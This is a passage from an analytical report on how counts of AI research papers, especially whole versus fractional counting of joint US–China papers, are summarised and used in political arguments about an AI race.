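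The results for conferences are harder to explain this way. Joint papers were more likely than others to appear at five leading AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS), where reviewers do not see the authors' names. That is evidence of quality that doesn't depend on citations, but the comparison was unmatched, so the higher rates could still be due to stronger teams.

The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. It remained when the researchers counted five years of citations instead of two, and when they required the first author to work in one country and the last author in the other. China's joint papers with India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada had more impact than its papers with the United States, whereas the most cited US partnership was with China. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States might therefore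 lose more than China from policies that discourage joint work, and they call for further research on this. Their suggestion assumes that collaboration causes the impact, which the matching can support but not prove.

### Restrictions on collaboration

Governments on both sides have made joint work riskier. The best-known American measure is the China Initiative, a Department of Justice programme against national security threats from China. According to *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023), it ran from November 2018 to February 2022, and researchers often name it as a significant factor in the decline in US–China papers. In 2018, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also investigated hundreds of scientists, mostly over resources they had received from China.

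Few studies try to isolate the effect of these measures, and the main ones are not about AI. According to AlShebli and colleagues, Jia and colleagues found a marked decline in US–China collaboration in the life sciences after the NIH investigations. Scientists interviewed for that study said the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Aghion and colleagues used the China Initiative to study whether Chinese research depends on American coauthors, and *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* lists their study among several that point to a decline since about 2019. NIH funds medical research, so its investigations may have had much less effect on computer scientists.

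*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) covered all fields and used timing to separate the effects of politics from those of the pandemic. China's joint papers with the United States began to drop in 2019, before the pandemic, and fell more than its papers with the European Union. Travel bans would have affected both partnerships. The comparison makes a political cause more likely, but it does not show which policy was responsible or rule out other differences between the United States and Europe as the cause.

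The effects of fear can be hard to date. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reported that most Chinese-origin scientists in America felt a chilling effect from possible investigations. It also reported that applications for National Science Foundation grants fell by 17 percent between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists. Most of that decade came before the China Initiative, so the initiative can't entirely explain the larger drop among Asian American scientists.

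*Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in May 2026. The bill could affect collaboration in the coming years because it would stop researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions or individuals, including on coauthored papers. Chinese policy can also affect the counts. In 2020, China's science ministry encouraged scholars to publish in domestic journals, many of which the databases behind these counts do not cover. Joint papers in those uncovered journals would be missing from the counts.

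A rule can change a count of conference papers without changing the research, as a dispute over NeurIPS shows. In 2026 the conference seemed to ban participants from some Chinese organisations, then withdrew the restriction after four days and apologised. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the influential Chinese organisation CAST still decided not to credit papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists. Chinese researchers may therefore send their work elsewhere, including work with American coauthors, so a fall in US–China papers at NeurIPS in 2026 would not necessarily mean that collaboration had fallen.

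### Migration, affiliations and growth at home

Many joint papers exist because a scientist moved from one country to the other. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved between the United States and China with similar scientists who had not. Among scientists in China, those who had come from the United States wrote 54 percent of their later papers with coauthors in the United States, compared with 3 percent for those who had not moved. Among scientists in the United States, those who had come from China wrote 42 percent of their later papers with coauthors in China, compared with 1.5 percent for the others.

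Among scientists who moved to China, the share of papers with American coauthors fell from 57 percent just after the move to about 36 percent a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, the share with Chinese coauthors rose from 45 to 51 percent. A wave of researchers returning to China could therefore raise the number of joint papers at first, but by less as their ties to America weaken.

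Recent migration seems to favour China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) tracks where top AI researchers work. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The Information attributes the rise to researchers increasingly choosing to stay and work in China. Researchers who never leave China don't gain former colleagues in the United States, so joint papers may become rarer years later even if no government forbids them.

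The addresses listed on papers can change even when the people and the work stay the same. If a researcher with posts in Shanghai and Boston gives up the Shanghai post, or stops listing it, papers written alone or with American colleagues will count as purely American instead of US–China. The NIH investigations, which concentrated on resources from China, gave researchers in America a reason to do this. In the scheme that NCSES uses for AI articles, such a paper would move from "international collaboration" to "domestic collaboration" or "single institution". An analyst can check how much this matters by recounting joint papers without those whose only link between the countries is one author with affiliations in both.

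Finally, the joint share can fall because domestic research grows faster than joint research. Hung attributes the growing concentration of AI publishing mainly to China's rising share. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, submissions to the NeurIPS conference rose 38 percent in 2025 to 21,575, of which 5,290 were accepted, and Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation on accepted papers. In a field growing at that rate, joint papers could increase by 20 percent in a year and still shrink as a share of the total.

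## How paper counts enter arguments about an AI race

A count of AI papers usually passes through several summaries before it reaches a politician or a newspaper reader. Each writer shortens the previous version, and the counting rule is often one of the first details cut. Without it, readers have more trouble seeing how much work the US and China share. In several well-known cases, though, readers were misled more by which figures writers chose to repeat than by the missing rule.

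### The AI Index in April 2026

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the full research chapter of the 2026 AI Index, gives the whole-counting rule in its notes but not on the page of highlights that opens the chapter.

One highlight is headed "China leads in research, while the U.S. leads in notable model development". To support the first half, Stanford HAI cites China's lead in publications and citations, and its increase from 33 of the 100 most cited papers in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The highlight does not give the American figure for 2024, which was 46. The chapter explains about 40 pages later that the United States was still first, but someone who read only the highlights could easily conclude that China leads in the most cited papers too.

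Lynch (2026) summarised the AI Index report for Stanford HAI on 13 April in *Inside the AI Index*. Under the heading "The Lead Evaporates", Lynch wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". The most specific evidence was that the top American AI model led by only 2.7 percent. Lynch also listed papers and citations among the areas where China was ahead, but did not give a counting rule.

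News stories then simplified the summary. SiliconANGLE's headline the same day, *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026), dropped both "appears" and "nearly". Rogelberg's Fortune article, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026), kept "nearly" and gave the two countries' shares of citations, again without the counting rule. Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, presented the nearly closed gap as a Chinese lead, partly on the basis of China's papers and citations.

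Copying also introduced errors. Wilkins gave American private investment as $258.9 billion, but Stanford HAI's figure is $285.9 billion. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) credited China with 23.2 percent of publications instead of 17.8 percent, probably using the number from the previous year's edition.

The claim reached Congress within three days. In *Comments to the House Oversight Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence and American Power*, Atkinson (2026), who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, told a roundtable that America was in a race with China. Atkinson said that China's share of the 100 most cited papers had grown "from 33 percent in 2021 to 41 percent in 2024", but left out the US share, which was 46 percent. Atkinson also warned that a Chinese victory would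 probably give China's military superior weapons.

Calling 41 papers out of 100 "41 percent" is correct, but readers may think of the figure as a slice of a whole, and under whole counting the slices overlap. The table shows both readings for the ten places in Stanford HAI's chart.

| The 100 most cited AI papers | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a US address | 64 | 46 |
| Papers with a Chinese address | 33 | 41 |
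| American share of the ten places' credits | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the ten places' credits | 23% | 26% |

China's share rose by eight points on the first reading and three on the second. The American decline was much larger on both. Atkinson left out the American figures, which showed that the United States was still ahead but also that its lead had shrunk from 31 papers to 5, the strongest evidence for the argument.

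Leaving out the counting rule probably didn't exaggerate China's lead in total publications, since whole counting tends to make that lead look smaller as a ratio. But without the rule, nobody who heard "41 percent" could know that some of those papers, and possibly all of them, were also American papers.

China's papers collected 1.6 times as many citations as American papers in 2024, but there were 2.4 times as many of them. The average American paper therefore received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one, at least among papers with a known country. The same data support both "China leads in citations" and "American papers are cited more." ITIF, Atkinson's think tank, had used the second description in *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), reporting that American publications had more impact.

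Articles on earlier editions of the index described the competition very differently. A caption in Borak's *Report shows China publishes the most AI research papers*, on the 2019 edition, attributed to Stanford the view that the AI battle between China and the United States was overblown. Stanford HAI's *AI Report Competition Grows Between China and US* presented the 2021 edition as evidence that the two were becoming peers. The articles also date China's lead differently. Borak has China passing the United States in 2006, while Stanford HAI's article says that China has produced more AI research since 2017. Differences in the papers covered are a more likely explanation than the counting rule, but readers couldn't tell which from the articles alone.

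### The forecast of 2019

In March 2019, the Allen Institute for AI published an analysis that was unusually open about its method. It counted a paper as American if any author had an American affiliation, and as Chinese if any author had a Chinese affiliation or the text was in Simplified Chinese. It also reported the overlap, which was 5.5 percent of American papers and 5.6 percent of Chinese ones.

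The institute treated organisations with web addresses ending in .com or .edu as American, and those ending in .cn or .hk (Hong Kong) as Chinese. A paper from the Chinese company Alibaba could therefore count as American. The .com rule had little effect, though, since fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had a .com address.

The institute's overlap figure of 5.5 percent covered all AI papers, but the headlines were about the most cited ones, where joint work is more common. CSET found that joint papers made up 24 percent of each country's top 5 percent of AI papers in 2019. The institute's figure therefore probably greatly understates how much of the highly cited work was shared.

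The institute credited the United States with 29 percent of the top 10 percent of papers in 2018 and China with 26.5 percent. It drew a straight line through the previous five years for each country and found that the lines would cross in early 2020. The gap was narrow enough that the counting rule could have determined which country was ahead. Across all computing papers that year, the fractional count was 76 percent of the whole count for the United States and 91 percent for China. If the same proportions held for the top 10 percent, the fractional shares would have been about 22 and 24 percent, and China would already have been ahead. The true effect may have been smaller, because in older data on highly cited papers across all fields, the ratio between the two countries hardly changed with the counting rule.

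The institute's title, "China May Overtake US in AI Research", was qualified by "may" and limited to research. MIT Technology Review's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* kept both qualifications. AI Business' *China To Overtake U.S. In AI Within 5 Years* (2019) dropped both and described the analysis as a sign that China would be years early in reaching its goal of becoming the world leader in AI. The Star connected the result to fears that China was racing ahead in driverless cars, virtual reality and 5G networks, which the institute had not measured.

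Newspapers presented the count as a race, but Oren Etzioni, who led the institute and wrote the analysis with Field Cady, saw it partly as an argument for openness to foreigners. In an interview with GeekWire, he called for more federal money for basic AI research and for more talented people to join the field, and described the institute's own international staff as a huge boon.

### A commission without a scorecard

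Official documents often describe AI as a race without citing paper counts. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the President. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it.

The commission had paper counts in its files, but the files don't show whether its members relied on them. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained thousands of pages of the commission's records through a freedom of information request. They included Elsevier's *Artificial intelligence*, a study of AI papers in Scopus from 1998 to 2017. EPIC (2020) also published a set of outside reports from the files, one of which has chapters comparing China with the world on paper output and high-impact papers.

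When the commission released its interim report in November 2019, Schmidt said the "best and most original papers" still came from the West, according to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. Schmidt gave no database, citation threshold or counting rule, so nobody could check the claim. The vice chair, Robert Work, said the commission had "tried not to have a scorecard" but wanted to set out how America could win. Fortune (2019) counted more than 50 mentions of China in the report.

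NSCAI's *The Final Report* (2021) was more openly competitive, describing itself as a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". The Washington Times (2021) quotes its judgement that China was an "AI peer in many areas", a claim that paper counts could support or weaken. But the report also said that America could compete with China "without ending collaborative AI research", as quoted by Xu Klein in the South China Morning Post.

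The commission's main request was more money for AI research. It asked the government to double its non-defence spending on this research every year, to reach $16 billion by the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The government spent about $3.3 billion that year, roughly a fifth of the target. The race argument may have influenced policy in other ways, but the commission did not get the research budget it asked for.

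Later American documents have kept the language of a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and divided it into parts on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These parts are mostly about building and selling AI systems, so counting papers differently would have little bearing on the plan.

### Chinese uses of the counts

Chinese writers use paper counts both to claim leadership and to point out weaknesses. *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), from the Shanghai news service Yicai, reported that China published 273,900 AI papers in 2024, 29 percent of the world total. The figures came from a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and a research arm of the academic publisher Springer Nature. The article gives no counting rule.

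Further down, the article reports that the United States led in citations of AI papers in top journals, with 42.9 percent against China's 40.2 percent. It ends by reporting that the two countries wrote 12,200 AI papers together in 2024, twice as many as in 2015. If the joint papers and China's total are drawn from the same set of papers, about 4.5 percent of China's "dominant" output had American coauthors. Yicai gives both numbers but does not explain that China's total probably includes the joint papers.

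The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a government institute, has made more modest claims. Its index of AI innovation in 46 countries combines 41 indicators and gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to Liu Yin (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. An official at the institute said China still trailed in the number of highly cited papers at top AI conferences.

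This was three months after American headlines about China erasing the American lead. Part of the difference comes from what each index measures. Another reason may be that being behind is useful to people in both Beijing and Washington who want money or policy changes. The Chinese index also presents China as catching up, since Liu reports that the gap narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025.

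Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, emphasized collaboration in its headline about another Chinese index. According to that index, research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. National totals can't show that difference, however analysts count joint papers.

### Adding the two countries together

Some writers add American and Chinese papers together to show that two countries dominate AI. This is where whole counting can most directly exaggerate a race, because the sum counts every US–China paper twice. The correct formula is:

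combined share = American share + Chinese share − share of US–China papers

MUFG, the bank that redrew Stanford HAI's chart, wrote that the United States and China together accounted for the majority of the 100 most cited papers of 2024. The United States had 46 and China, by Stanford HAI's separate figure, had 41. These add up to 87, but some papers may be counted for both countries, so the number of different papers could be anywhere from 46 to 87. The two countries would fall short of a majority only if at least 37 of China's 41 papers also had an American address, which is very unlikely. MUFG's claim is therefore almost certainly right, but "87 of the top 100" would almost certainly be wrong.

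The Chinese index raises the same problem. Liu reports that in 2025 the two countries published 59.9 percent of the world's papers on embodied AI, the branch that deals with robots and other physical machines. The article does not explain how the institute treated joint papers. If it added the two countries' whole counts, and 5 percent of all papers on the subject were joint US–China papers, the true combined share would be 54.9 percent.

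Whole counting can also understate China's lead over a group of other countries. Yicai reports that China's output had passed that of the European Union and the United States combined by 2022. If the white paper added whole counts for those two, it counted papers with both European and American authors twice. Without the double counting, the combined total would be lower, so the claim would still hold.

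In *Is There an AI Cold War?*, Bryson and Malikova (2021) tested the idea of a two-country AI race using international AI patents and the market value of the companies that held them. They chose these measures because people who describe such a race often use them. Neither measure supported the idea that only the United States and China matter in AI. Comparing only those two countries will always make the race look like a two-country one, so a count of papers should also include the rest of the world.

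### The same papers as leaks and as cooperation

American politicians can hold a paper written with Chinese coauthors against the universities that produced it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has published two reports on such papers. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), written with the House education committee, identified almost 9,000 papers that researchers with American defence or intelligence funding had written with coauthors in China. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) identified about 1,400 papers with American defence funding and Chinese partners from a more recent two-year period. More than half involved institutions linked to China's military research and industry. Both reports cover many fields besides AI and treat the papers as evidence that American taxpayers are helping China's armed forces.

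Like whole counting, these counts include a paper in full if it lists at least one Chinese address, however many American authors it has. This is reasonable for a security question, because a single coauthor may see all of a project's data. Fractional counting would be the wrong method here, because a coauthor's share of a paper doesn't measure how much they could leak.

Paper counts are still a poor measure of how much knowledge leaked. Anyone in China can read a published paper whether or not it has a Chinese coauthor. Any loss must therefore come from what partners learn outside the paper, such as unpublished data or laboratory skills, which publication records don't include. Knowledge can also flow the other way. Wu and colleagues estimated that 45 percent of the people who led US–China papers in 2023 worked in China, so American coauthors often joined projects that others had designed.

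Journalists have also used counts of joint papers as evidence of cooperation, as The National did when it cited its ten-year total of US–China AI papers to show that the two countries cooperate despite their rivalry. Such a total is weak evidence of friendly relations between the governments, which may disapprove of the papers their researchers write.

Counts of researchers are used in a similar range of arguments. On 16 April 2026, the Select Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American AI technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified that Chinese researchers had made up as much as half of those at leading conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022. He used this as evidence that Chinese laboratories make real innovations and don't only copy. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*, Carson said that 38 percent of top AI researchers in America come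 from China, and argued for welcoming them.

Neither figure is comparable with a count of papers by address. The Carnegie Endowment, whose research Chan cites, put the share of top AI researchers working in China in 2022 at 27.1 percent. Most of the difference between that and "half" is probably Chinese researchers who work abroad, many of them in the United States. Using the larger number to measure China's strength would therefore credit China with people who add to the American total.

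### Counts of notable models

People who doubt that papers matter often compare countries by their AI models instead, but Stanford HAI uses whole counting for notable models too. Whole counting probably affects model counts less than paper counts, because companies make nearly all notable models and most companies develop theirs alone. Stanford HAI does not report how many models it counted for both the US and China.

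The list is less stable than the rule. The full chapter gives 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025. The web version, also titled *Research and Development* (2026), now gives 59 and 35 in an otherwise identical sentence. Late additions are the likely reason, because the chapter used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026 and Epoch AI keeps adding models.

| Notable models of 2025 | United States | China | Gap | Ratio |
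|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chapter | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.67 |
| Web version | 59 | 35 | 24 | 1.69 |

The American lead is 20 percent larger in the web version when measured as a gap but practically the same when measured as a ratio. Rogelberg and Atkinson both used the figures 50 and 30, which were correct at the time but no longer match the website.

Late additions are more likely to change a trend. The full chapter reports that the number of notable models fell in every major region in 2025, and its charts show a world total of 95, down from 98 in 2024. The web version adds 14 credits for the United States and China, which means at least nine more models. Those additions would turn the fall into a rise, unless the 2024 total has grown as well. A politician who cited the original figures as evidence of a slowdown could be mistaking a delay in record-keeping for a drop in output.

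### Critics of the race narrative and their opponents

Many critics of the race narrative worry less about whether the numbers are right than about the narrative's effects on people who believe it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race could push developers to neglect safety, make it harder for countries to talk to each other, and start a real race where none existed. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which disputes the evidence that China was racing the United States to build superhuman AI. If the critics are right, an exaggerated paper count can do harm even if that count alone changes nobody's decision.

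As with joint papers, the trend in the narrative depends on whether one uses a count or a share. Imbrie and colleagues at CSET (2020), in *Mainframes*, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. The number that presented AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell.

A newer line of criticism uses patents. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found that citations between the two countries' patents had become more common. Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American technology, much more than American patents rely on Chinese work. Fang and colleagues conclude that neither competition nor separation adequately describes the relationship.

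Patent totals need as much care as paper counts. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford centre on China's economy, gives 183,302 Chinese AI patents and 48,197 American ones for 2023. Each total covers patents from one country's patent office, wherever the inventor works. A Chinese company's American patent therefore counts as American, and an invention patented in both countries counts in both totals.

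The main reply to the critics is that the rivalry is visible without any papers. Supporters of this view include members of Congress from both chambers and the experts who advise them:

- USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from a commission that reports to Congress on relations with China, argues that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour.
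- Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, quotes witnesses at the April hearing. One called computing power the most important input to winning, and another put China's best AI about seven months behind America's.
- Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that export controls were important for preserving America's advantages.
- Office of Senator Banks (2026) carried remarks by Representative Brian Mast, who called advanced chips the keystone of the American position. Mast has introduced a bill to tighten congressional oversight of chip exports.
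- USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) links Chinese developers' practice of releasing their models openly to China's industrial strength.

This reply gives convincing evidence of rivalry. Governments restrict chip exports because they believe they are competing, and recounting papers would not change that belief. Quaggin, reporting on the April hearing, quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, as accusing China of being willing to "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot". The argument depended on chips and stolen technology, not on how many papers the two countries had written.

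Competition over chips is weaker evidence of a race with a finishing line that one country will cross first, because two countries can compete for decades without either winning. Joint papers don't settle whether there is such a race either, because researchers from rival countries can work together, as American and Chinese researchers do.

The alternative measures have counting problems too. Stanford HAI's figure for American private investment in AI is 23 times its figure for China, but Lynch warns that the comparison probably understates China's spending because it leaves out government investment funds. Those funds put an estimated $912 billion into various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023.

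### Whether the counting rule changes anyone's mind

The evidence linking counting rules to public opinion comes from traced examples like these, not from experiments. The examples show where a qualification was dropped, but not whether dropping it changed anyone's beliefs. A member of Congress who heard that China had 41 percent of the top papers, for example, might already have been convinced by the chip-smuggling cases.

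A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether the way papers are counted and reported changes readers' views. Researchers would randomly assign readers to three groups and show them counts based on the same set of AI papers. The first group would see whole counts for the United States and China, the second fractional counts, and the third whole counts with the number of joint papers. All readers would then say which country leads, by how much, and whether the government should restrict joint research.

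Switching from whole to fractional counting changes the ratio between the two countries by perhaps a tenth to a fifth, which readers may not notice unless it reverses the order. Adding the number of joint papers gives readers new information by showing that the two totals overlap. Of the three versions, this last one seems the most likely to change how people think about a race, if any does.
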